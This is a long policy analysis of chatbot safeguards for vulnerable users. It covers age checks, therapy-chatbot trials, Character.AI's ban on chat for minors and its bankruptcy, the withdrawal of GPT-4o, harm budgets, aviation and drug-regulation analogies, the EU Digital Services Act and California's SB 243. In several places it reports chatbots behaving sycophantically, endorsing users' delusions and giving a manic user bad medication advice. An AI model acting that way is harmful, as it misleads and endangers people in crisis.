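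Adults whom software mistakes for children lose features until they prove their age, and some refuse to. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of reliance on companion chatbots, one user says a platform restricted them and asked for a face check, and they left because they worried about exposing personal information.

Monitoring costs everyone some privacy, because a classifier has to read all the messages to find the few that matter.

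A safeguard can also drive people to a product with fewer safeguards, which is called displacement. The company may not notice, because those people disappear from its statistics. If the users it served worst all left, its failure rate would fall.

### People who use chatbots because they cannot get care

Kaveladze and colleagues cite estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults use general chatbots for mental health support, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. Many have trouble getting other support. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were not accepting new patients, and a 2025 estimate that Americans wait an average of 48 days for behavioural health care.

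Their interviews show why some people turn to a chatbot instead of a person. Cost was one reason. One participant had struggled to find a therapist after moving to the United States. Another worked remotely, saw few people and used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Some had friends but did not want to wear them out. One wished they had a person to talk to and said they would not wish their position on anybody.

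The participants valued getting an immediate, cheap and non-judgemental reply. They all used chatbots for support at least once a week, so the study leaves out anyone who tried one, found it useless and stopped. It shows why people want this help, but it doesn't show whether the help works.

### Trials of therapy chatbots and tutors

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). It tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting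 list, and the gap remained at eight weeks. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

A drop 3.5 points larger than the waiting-list group's is a substantial benefit. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so part of the difference may come from attention and hope. The trial does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist.

Staff also supervised the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from Therabot. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 people, a product with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions.

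Other evidence is weaker. Vecchione and colleagues note that several early studies in which therapy chatbots reduced depression were conducted wholly or mainly by employees of the companies selling the chatbots. Nearly half of new studies of AI in mental health now involve systems built on language models, but only a small minority of these systems have been clinically validated.

Therabot's results do not transfer to ChatGPT or Claude, which have many purposes and no clinician following each conversation. Likewise, the failures of general chatbots are not evidence against Therabot. But people mostly use the general products. Vecchione and colleagues invited users of either kind of chatbot to take part, and everyone who joined used a general one. Purpose-built services can also close, as Woebot did, so a company that refers users to one has to check that it still exists.

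AI can also help or harm learning, depending partly on its design. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a specially designed AI tutor with well-taught physics classes for 194 Harvard students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two GPT-4 tools with Turkish high-school students studying mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it, the students scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had access to either tool. A version that gave hints designed with teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

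This is good evidence for changing what a chatbot does instead of taking it away, because a school that banned both versions would have prevented the harm from the first but also lost the benefit of the second.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters. It told Fortune (2025) that it would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then reduce the limit until they ended by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company was under pressure from regulators and families' lawsuits.

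There was a good case for the ban, because Character.AI's characters did badly when Liao and colleagues later tested them. But some teenagers were distressed by the loss. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, but also reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Some companion users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* wanted sensible limits for younger people and no sexual material, but objected to losing emotional and creative support as well.

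The ban was also easy to get around. The day after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site, says that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. The ban gives them more reason to lie, because a 15-year-old who gives her real age now loses the chats altogether instead of just some features. If she lies, she gets the adult product, with less protection than she had before the ban.

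Little is known about where the other teenagers went. Some probably stopped using chatbots, and others may have moved to ChatGPT or to a less careful companion app. Let d be the share of users who move to another product and r the risk there compared with the old one. If they use the new product as much as they used the old one, the ban reduces harm from chatbot replies only when d × r is less than 1. If half of them move, the new product has to be at least twice as dangerous to cancel the gain.

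The tests by Liao and colleagues give a rough estimate of r. Measured by the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour, r is about 0.9 for a move from Character.AI's "Best Friend" to Replika and 0.2 for a move to GPT-5.5, so the ban would have reduced harmful conversations even if every teenager had moved to one of these two. Displacement would have cancelled that reduction only if many teenagers had moved to much more harmful products or talked for much longer. The calculation leaves out the distress of losing a companion and any good the old one was doing.

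New national rules on humanlike AI took effect in China in July 2026, and several large providers restricted or retired companions that users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts and several thousand comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Some people moved their companions to other services, and some considered rebuilding them on their own computers, which takes equipment and skill. A companion that runs at home has no age check and no company staff to notice a crisis. The study examined how people understood the loss, so its sample cannot show how many responded in these ways.

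### The bankruptcy and the chat logs

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward.

Accounts of Character.ai's bankruptcy suggest that protecting children did not ruin the company. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe legal costs as a contributing cause but the business as unsustainable even without them. According to *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026), computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month, while monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million. If revenue was close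 to that figure, computing alone cost more than the company earned. The ban may have lost the company some customers, but serving them would have added to its computing costs.

Character.ai's bankruptcy sale exposed a privacy risk that few users are likely to have considered. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. A court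 was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

That promise can cover only users the company has identified as minors. If a 14-year-old registered as an adult to get round the ban, her conversations may go to the buyer with everyone else's. Any safeguard that relies on stored history carries this risk, because the company can later sell or lose the conversations it keeps to spot danger.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

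OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. After protests, it restored the model for paying users, then withdrew it again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies the #Keep4o campaign against the removal of GPT-4o, in which some users described the model as an irreplaceable companion. They also objected to having no choice. But GPT-4o was the model in most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, and clinicians found fewer undesired replies from its successor. The first removal was part of a product launch and not mainly a safety measure, but it shows what users could lose if a model were withdrawn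 for safety reasons.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that cost across many such events. They collected 30 cases since 2023 in which a company changed or discontinued an AI companion. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of them. For 19 events, they ran classifiers over about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used three unrelated Reddit forums to adjust for wider changes in mood.

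After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.11% would afterwards. The 95% interval for suicidal thoughts runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%, so there may have been no increase.

The larger differences were between kinds of event. When a company took away something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play romance, the rise in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% greater than when it did not. When a company gave users no practical help with the change, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more than when it did, though this difference shrank over the following days. Companies gave no such help in 22 of the 30 events.

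These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change. Apart from cases where users lost access completely, the researchers included only events that had provoked a documented negative reaction. People who post in a forum about their companion are likely to be more attached than most users, and a classifier may misclassify exaggerations such as "I'm dying without 4o". The estimates are also based on what people wrote and don't measure suicide attempts. Even so, a company about to withdraw a companion has good reason to expect distress and prepare for it.

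### Changing the product for everyone or only for some

A universal safeguard changes the product for all users, while a targeted one applies only to people the company has identified as at risk. Making a model less sycophantic is a universal safeguard that needs no monitoring, and it could have helped the London man in his manic week. Moving a distressed user's conversation to another model is a targeted safeguard. Do and colleagues report that some ChatGPT users complained when this interrupted conversations with a model they had chosen for emotional support.

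A chatbot with memory can recall a user's exam dates, but it can also carry a delusion from one day to the next. A company worried about this could remove memory for everyone or only for users its classifier flags.

Suppose a million people use the product and 1,500 of them are in crisis. The classifier catches 900 of those and wrongly flags about 1,000 other users. Losing the product's memory counts as one unit of harm to a user who is not in crisis. The table shows the net benefit under three assumptions about how much losing it helps a user who is.

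| Good done per person in crisis | Remove memory for everyone | Remove it only for flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| 500 units | −248,500 | 449,000 |
| 1,000 units | 501,500 | 899,000 |
| 2,000 units | 2,001,500 | 1,799,000 |

Removing memory for everyone protects the 600 people the classifier misses but inconveniences almost a million more. It is the better choice only if the benefit to each person in crisis is more than about 1,660 times the inconvenience to each of the other users. A universal safeguard is therefore best when most people would hardly miss what it removes, or when the classifier is poor.

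The table is based on the doubtful assumption that losing memory helps everyone in crisis. OpenAI uses safety summaries of earlier conversations to help recognise danger, and someone who has described a suicide attempt may not want to describe it again. Losing history can also hurt users. When the companion app Chai experimented with showing only the last 14 days of chat, users objected because they liked to resume older conversations. A better design would keep facts that help with safety, let users see and correct them, and stop the chatbot from treating an old delusion as fact.

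### Design rules and the evidence for them

Kaveladze and colleagues propose that a response should be in proportion to the risk, a principle they take from public health, along with harm reduction and respect for autonomy. If a woman writes that she feels worthless, for example, the AI would ask her about suicide before doing anything more drastic. They do not test the principle, and no trial described here has compared a graduated response with a uniform one for people in a real crisis.

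Companies should also try changing how a chatbot answers before they remove access. The Turkish mathematics experiment supports this directly, because the redesigned chatbot kept the benefit and avoided most of the harm. The evidence is less direct for mental health, where Mock and colleagues' safety instruction reduced failures without ending conversations but was tested only with simulated teenagers. If a model still fails often after such changes, removing access may be right, as it arguably was for Character.AI.

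Users whom a safeguard wrongly restricts need a way to appeal. ChatGPT lets adults prove their age, and China's new rules require providers of humanlike AI to have appeal channels. But an appeal that requires a selfie does little for people who left rather than take one. To show that appeals work, a company would need to publish how many people appealed, how long they waited, how often it reversed its decision, and how many restricted users left without appealing.

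Designers can leave information and support available while removing encouragement to stay. Character.AI had new characters email users to draw them into more chats, and stopping those emails would take no help away from anyone. Vecchione and colleagues also point to constant validation and the lack of natural stopping points as encouragement to stay. The best evidence is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a more relationship-seeking chatbot did not detectably improve emotional health. Making a chatbot less relationship-seeking may therefore take little away from the average user, although the trial cannot rule out a loss for the loneliest.

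When a company has to end something, it can give notice, let people export their conversations and offer a chance to say goodbye. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended. Their own results favour practical help, but they are observational, and companies that offer such help may differ in other ways. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. They also designed prototypes with planned endings, such as a cloud-shaped companion with a limited life. They offered these as material for discussion, not as tested treatments.

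### Adults who want to take the risk

Many adults would reject some of these protections. We let adults drink, climb mountains and stay in bad relationships, and a lonely man who prefers an affectionate chatbot to an evening alone is harming nobody else. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study knew about the risks of dependence and kept using chatbots anyway. The researchers see this as a constrained choice, because the participants couldn't get better support. That is a reason to provide better support, but removing the chatbot would only leave these people with one fewer option.

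The usual reply is that a crisis can impair the judgment behind the choice we are supposed to respect. A manic man who demands that a chatbot help him spend his savings tonight may be horrified next month. Suicidal intent can also pass. Declining to help with a suicide plan protects the person's ability to make later choices, and it restricts their freedom far less than a forced hospital stay.

This reply is convincing when someone makes a dangerous request in an acute crisis, but it justifies little beyond that. Someone can be depressed and still be fully able to decide that they want a companion with a warm voice. Software is also bad at telling who is impaired. Even with the better classifier described earlier, more than four in ten of the adults it restricted would not be in crisis. Limits that adults have not agreed to should therefore be narrow and end when the danger passes.

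Longer limits are easier to defend if people choose them while they are well. A woman with bipolar disorder could ask a chatbot to stop helping with business plans whenever she mentions going two nights without sleep, and require a day's delay before she can cancel the instruction. She would be restricting herself, using knowledge about her illness that no company has.

User preferences are a weaker argument for keeping a sycophantic model, because people may like replies that are bad for them, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggested. Respecting adults also does not oblige a company to run the same model indefinitely. People who depended on GPT-4o could reasonably expect a warning and a copy of their conversations, but OpenAI did not owe them continued access to a model it had good reason to think was less safe than its replacement.

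## Whether safety requirements should rise with the number of users

Suppose two chatbots each give a dangerous reply to one user in 10,000 every week. If one has a million users and the other has 1.2 billion, the first gives dangerous replies to 100 people a week and the second to 120,000. Someone choosing between them faces the same risk with either, but a health minister would see a much bigger problem in the second. Regulators who judge a product by harm per user would hold both chatbots to the same standard, while regulators who judge it by total harm would require the larger one to be far safer per user.

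### Harm budgets

A harm budget turns total harm into a standard. A regulator or company decides how many severe failures it will tolerate in a given period, and the permitted failure rate follows:

permitted failure rate = permitted failures ÷ users

If a company limits severe failures to 100 a week, a product with a million users can fail at most 1 user in 10,000 each week, while a product with 1.2 billion can fail at most 1 in 12 million. The limit applies to failures rather than harms because a company can observe a bad reply far more easily than its effect on someone's life.

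These rates look strict partly because they are calculated over all weekly users. Suppose severe failures happen only to people who show explicit signs of suicidal intent, and that 0.15% of users do. The small product has 1,500 such users a week and is allowed to fail one in 15 of them. The large one has 1.8 million and is allowed to fail one in 18,000. Few people would accept a failure rate of one in 15 from any product, so a fixed budget is much too lenient on small ones. The large product's limit is reasonable but hard to check. Testers would need about 54,000 realistic crisis conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that it met the limit, compared with about 45 for the small product.

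A company could guarantee zero failures only by closing the product, which would also hurt the people it helps. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) makes the same point about aircraft, which are completely safe only if they never fly. A product that stays open therefore needs a failure budget above zero, though this may sound like permission to hurt people.

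### A thousand small firms and one large one

Suppose a thousand chatbot firms have a million users each, and each firm fails 1 in 10,000 of its users every week. Each firm then fails 100 people a week, and together they fail 100,000. If the firms merge and the failure rate stays the same, the total is still 100,000 and nobody is worse off. But a limit of 100 failures a week per firm, which every firm met before the merger, would now require the merged firm to become a thousand times safer, unless it split up again.

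This is a good argument against treating size itself as a reason for stricter safety requirements, because a death is just as bad when the app has few users. Anyone who wants to require more of a large firm has to identify some other difference that justifies it.

A large firm can spread the cost of safety over more people. Suppose a new safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents one severe failure a year for every million users. Each prevented failure costs $10 million at a firm with a million users and $10,000 at a firm with a billion. A regulator who valued everyone's safety equally might still require the safeguard only from the large firm.

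A simple model shows how much stricter the standard should be. Let N be the number of users, p the failure rate and h the cost to society of one failure. Suppose safety work costs c ÷ p, so that halving the failure rate always doubles the cost. The combined cost of safety work and failures is c ÷ p + N × h × p, which is lowest when

p = √(c ÷ (N × h))

The best failure rate therefore falls with the square root of the number of users. If 1 in 10,000 is the best rate for a million users, a product with 1.2 billion should have a rate about 35 times lower, or 1 in 346,000. It would still fail about 3,500 people a week, compared with 100 for the small product. On this model, a large firm should meet a stricter rate than a small one, but need not keep its total failures as low. The square root comes from the assumed cost curve, and some costs, such as human review, roughly double when the number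 of users doubles.

A large firm sees rare failures more often than a small one. A failure that affects 1 user in 10 million each week would occur about 100 times a week among a billion users, but only about once every ten weeks among a million. The large firm can therefore find patterns that a small firm would miss. But a thousand firms with a million users each would have the same 100 cases between them and could learn as much by pooling their reports, which is a reason to require every firm to share what it finds.

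If a thousand AI firms merged into one with a billion users, a bad update would reach all those users at once, whereas separate firms would rarely make the same mistake in the same week. But many small products run on a large company's model. If all thousand firms used the same one, a fault in it could still reach everyone, so the stricter safety requirements should apply to the model's developer.

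When one firm serves nearly everybody, people it treats badly have few alternatives. This applies only partly to ChatGPT, which has large rivals. ChatGPT's influence on the rest of the industry may matter more. Saltz and Leibowicz focus on general chatbots from the leading developers because those developers are best placed to set trends and make changes that reach many people.

### Two objections to counting only total harm

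A limit on total harm could penalise a safe product for being popular. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and fails 1 in a million each week, or 100 people. If the limit were 50 failures a week, the company could comply by closing half its accounts, which would prevent 50 failures. But if 1% of those 50 million people moved to an app that failed 1 user in 1,000 each week, that app would fail 500 of them. A company that exceeds the limit should therefore have to look for affordable improvements, but should not have to turn users away.

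A limit on total harm would also allow small, risky apps. An app that fails 1 in 1,000 users each week would stay within the limit if it had only 50,000 users, because it would fail only 50 people a week. But each of those users would face a thousand times the risk of someone using a popular product that fails 1 in a million. Regulators can address this by also limiting harm per user.

### How aviation uses both measures

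The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses both fleet risk and individual risk to decide whether a defect in airliners already in service needs fixing. The method is in the agency's draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which it released for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). Fleet risk is the harm the FAA expects from the defect over the remaining life of all the affected aircraft. Individual risk is the chance, per hour of flight, that the defect will kill a particular person on board.

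In one of the handbook's examples, a part in an aircraft's entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. Engineers estimate that about 1 short circuit in 200 would lead to a crash, and that a crash would kill 68% of the people on board. The individual risk is 3.5 deaths per billion flight hours, nearly 30 times lower than the guideline of 1 in 10 million.

But an average of 335 of these aircraft will each fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, and the FAA would expect about nine short circuits over that time. It calculates fleet risk by multiplying the expected number of crashes by the share of people on board who would die. The result here is 0.03, which exceeds the guideline of 0.02, so the FAA concludes that the defect appears to warrant a mandatory repair. With only 100 aircraft, the fleet risk would have been about 0.009 and the same defect would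 have met both guidelines.

The National Academies explain that the individual limit covers the opposite case, in which a fleet is so small that the total risk looks acceptable even though the people on board face too much risk. British safety regulation follows a similar principle. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes official guidance that regulators must address both the risk to individuals and the concerns of society.

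Regulators could do the same for chatbots. In the table, the ceiling is 1 severe failure per 50,000 users a week, and extra duties begin at 100 severe failures a week. Both figures are invented.

| Product | Weekly users | Failure rate | Failures a week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, careful app | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Meets both limits |
| Small, risky app | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Breaks the ceiling |
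| Popular chatbot | 1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 500 | Passes the trigger |

The risky app would have to improve quickly or shut down. The popular chatbot could keep operating, but its owner would have to accept closer inspection and make any improvement worth its cost.

The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers can trace a crash back to a part, while nobody knows how often a chatbot's bad reply leads to a death. Even for aircraft, the National Academies criticised the FAA for comparing a single best estimate with its guideline and ignoring the margin of error. An estimate for chatbots could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

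A risk estimate also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA calculated that the flaw in its flight controls would cause 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life if nobody fixed it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That was hundreds of times above the guideline. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

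### What pilots report and chatbot users may not

Aviation also has a system for learning from mistakes before they cause accidents. The FAA and the industry combine 104 sources of data, including flight recordings and confidential reports that crews submit voluntarily. If several crews describe the same kind of near miss, the FAA can investigate. The National Academies stress that such a system depends on trust and on rules about how people may use the reports, both of which take time to develop. It can also be slow, with some requests for data taking months.

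Chatbot companies could copy aviation's confidential reporting, but they have no equivalent of pilots, who are trained to recognise a near miss and usually survive to report it. A man whose chatbot has agreed that his neighbours are spying on him may think the conversation went well. His sister or psychiatrist might recognise the problem but may never read the conversation. A reporting system for chatbots would therefore need to accept reports from families, clinicians and the companies' own staff. It would also need access to the companies' records, because a relative may remember what a chatbot wrote but be unable to open the account.

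### Monitoring medicines after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its harms. For some drugs with serious risks, it also requires a plan that may include special training for doctors, regular tests for patients or a register of everyone who takes the drug. When deciding whether to require a plan, the FDA must by law consider six factors, none of which is decisive on its own. One is the size of the population likely to use the drug (FDA, 2019).

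The FDA considers more than how the number of users multiplies a drug's harm. It also asks whether many people are likely to use the drug for purposes the agency has not approved, according to *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Determinations*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. Inside Health Policy reported that the final guidance kept this policy, although drug companies had argued that it might exceed the agency's powers.

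A better reason to care about a chatbot's size may be that more users means more people using it in ways its designers never tested. Millions of people may come to use a product built for writing emails and code as a therapist, without any company or regulator having approved it for that. A company could therefore be required to test any sensitive use that reaches a certain number of people, even if it never advertised the product for that use.

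Drug trials can miss rare side effects, just as pre-release tests can miss rare chatbot failures. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports after a drug goes on sale, and compares the rate of a problem among patients taking the drug with the usual rate in similar people. Companies must normally assess their safety plans 18 months, three years and seven years after approval.

That schedule would be far too slow for chatbots. A medicine stays chemically the same, but an AI company may replace its model several times in 18 months, so the first assessment could cover a product that nobody uses any more. Doctors also know which patients take a drug, at what dose and for what illness, whereas a chatbot has no standard dose. Its benefits are hard to weigh against a rare death because they range from help with spreadsheets to company late at night.

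### The European Union's threshold of 45 million users

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already places general obligations on online services and heavier ones on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, about 10% of its population. *DSA Recital 76* explains that very large services can cause risks to society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones. Under the text of the law, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, very large services cannot use an exemption meant for small businesses, so a firm with 20 employees and 50 million users would not qualify for it.

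On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The designation brought the number of services in the Act's top tier to 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

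ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act is based on the 159.1 million people in the Union who use its search feature each month, but most conversations about loneliness or suicide do not need a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, as a system related to search. If that argument fails, the Act's heaviest duties could leave out many of the conversations that matter most to vulnerable users.

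The process is also slow. ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued in February for designating it. The extra duties will begin about 15 months after OpenAI disclosed that figure. Companies also report their own user numbers, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out.

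Under a threshold of this kind, a service with 44 million users escapes the extra duties and one with 46 million does not, although they may cause almost the same harm. Lawmakers anticipated that the number might need changing, and the European Commission (2025) has reviewed how it designates services. But any single number will miss a companion app with a few million users, many of them lonely or very young.

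Rules written for social networks also work poorly for private conversations. The DSA lets researchers request data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. That includes millions of posts on a social network, but almost everything relevant to a user's mental health on ChatGPT is private. The provision for approved researchers is more promising because it lets them request other data to study serious risks and whether the company's safeguards work.

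### Releasing updates in stages

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update by giving it to a small group first. A stopping rule sets out in advance when the company must halt the release. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with its sycophantic update of April 2025, but no rule forced the company to stop. Vecchione and colleagues use that update to argue that recognising a risk is different from making it a priority. OpenAI afterwards promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch and to add a trial phase that users could opt into.

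Suppose a company with 1.2 billion users allows at most 100 severe failures a week across all of them, and it gives an update to 1% of users for a week. If the update just meets the limit, the company should expect one failure among these 12 million people. If the company stops any update that causes four or more failures in this group, it would have about a 2% chance of stopping one that just meets the limit. It would have a 99% chance of stopping an update with ten times the permitted rate, after about ten failures instead of the 1,000 that a full release would have caused that week.

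An update with only twice the permitted rate would pass this stage about 86% of the time. The company could then extend it to 10% of users and halt the rollout at 16 failures, which would catch the problem about 84% of the time. These calculations assume that failures are independent and that the company detects all of them. A week is too short to reveal harm that builds up over months, so the company would need to keep monitoring the first group after the full release.

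### Publishing failure rates

Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, has called for chatbot companies to disclose more about how their products affect mental health. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, also quotes his warning that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. One remedy is to require companies to publish the same measurements on a fixed schedule, whatever the results.

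Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI had published the share of users with possible psychosis or mania to show how small it was. Readers need that share, the number of people it represents, and how many of those people received a bad reply.

Publishing failure rates could make the companies that look hardest for failures look worse. If two chatbots each fail 1,000 people, a company that detects 90% of its failures will report 900 and one that detects 60% will report 600, so the less careful company will look safer. Companies should therefore publish an estimate of the share of failures they detect, with a margin of error, alongside every failure rate.

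### Sharing reports of incidents

Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies were developing their responses to suicide and self-harm largely in isolation, and that legal and competitive worries limited what they shared. They want common standards and tests, and ways to measure whether safeguards work without exposing users' private conversations. Their proposals came out of preparations for a workshop that the Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's New York offices in March 2026. More than 50 people took part, including company staff, clinicians and people who had been suicidal. Competing companies are evidently willing to discuss the problem, but a reporting system would also need the independence to publish findings that embarrassed them.

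News reports can reveal a new kind of AI failure, but they do not show how common it is, and a near miss in a private conversation will rarely become news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) relied on such reports, analysing 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents, with one media article for each entry. It did not check whether companies carried out the remedies that the articles described.

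A shared reporting system could begin with a short, standard report giving the type of failure, the model, the length of the conversation and what the company changed. If one company found that its chatbot became more likely to endorse delusions after 200 messages, the others could test for the same fault that week. Companies will share less if each report can be used against them in court. But complete legal protection would be unfair to injured families, so any protection should cover only the report and leave the original conversation available as evidence.

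### Auditing real conversations

Outside auditors need access to real conversations because a company's own documents may reveal little. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that their technical reports contained little about protecting individual users, and that none of their websites identified who was accountable for responsible AI.

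The DSA's audits and data access are the closest existing model, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see researchers' access as one of the main benefits of ChatGPT's designation. Auditors should also see conversations that the company's classifier did not flag, since those contain the crises it missed. With the 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate used earlier, only about one unflagged user in 6,600 would be in crisis, so reading conversations at random would invade the privacy of thousands of people to find one case. It would be better to sample heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold and lightly from the rest, then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. Software could do the first reading inside the company's systems, and auditors would see only a few conversations, with names removed.

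### Duties for every product, and more for the largest

The DSA's structure, with general duties for all services and additional ones for large services, would also suit chatbots. Every product could be required to stay under a ceiling on harm per user, respond safely to explicit suicidal intent and provide a way to report failures. Larger products would also need staged releases, published harm rates and outside audits. The general duties could also cover the design features that Vecchione and colleagues blame for dependence. Some of these design duties, such as not sending messages that urge a lonely user to come back, cost very little, so there is no reason to exempt small companies from them.

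The thresholds could depend on the number of vulnerable users instead of all users. If 0.15% of a general chatbot's 45 million users are vulnerable, that is 67,500 people. If 5% of a companion app's 2 million users are vulnerable, that is 100,000 people. The DSA's threshold would cover the chatbot but not the companion app, even though the app has more users who could be badly hurt.

However, a company would have to monitor private conversations to count its vulnerable users, and it could lower the count by using a worse classifier. A practical rule could add duties when a product passes a threshold for total users or is designed for companionship or emotional support. General chatbots below the threshold would still need attention if many people use them for support, and regular anonymous surveys could identify these chatbots without anyone reading users' conversations.

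## Duties set by legislatures and claimed in courts

The Digital Services Act bases duties on the number of users, but few laws on chatbots do. Legislatures have mostly required specific safeguards from every company whose product meets the law's definition. State governments and bereaved families have also asked courts to hold companies responsible under much older laws.

### The kinds of legal duty

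| Duty | How it is meant to protect users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users who remember that they are talking to software should trust it less | Many people who come to harm already know |
| Crisis protocol | The company detects signs of suicide risk and refers the user to help | The classifier misses people, and users can ignore a referral |
| Limits for minors | The company removes risky features or caps time | The company has to know who is a minor |
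| Age check | The limits reach the right users | Errors and loss of privacy |
| Alert to a parent | An adult can step in | The parent may be the danger |
| Risk assessment | The company looks for dangers before release and reduces them | The company is judging its own product |
| Liability | The threat of damages or penalties gives the company a reason to prevent harm | It comes after the harm, and causation is hard to prove |

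The most common duties are disclosure and crisis protocols, probably because they are cheap and change the product little. Disclosure may also be the weakest duty. A notice that ChatGPT is software would not have shown the London man that its advice about olanzapine was wrong. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic could spiral into delusion.

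### California's first chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*. The statute, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

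The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may be unsure whether general chatbots fall under this definition. The better reading is that ChatGPT does, because it can meet social needs and people use it for more than work.

A company that offers such a chatbot must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

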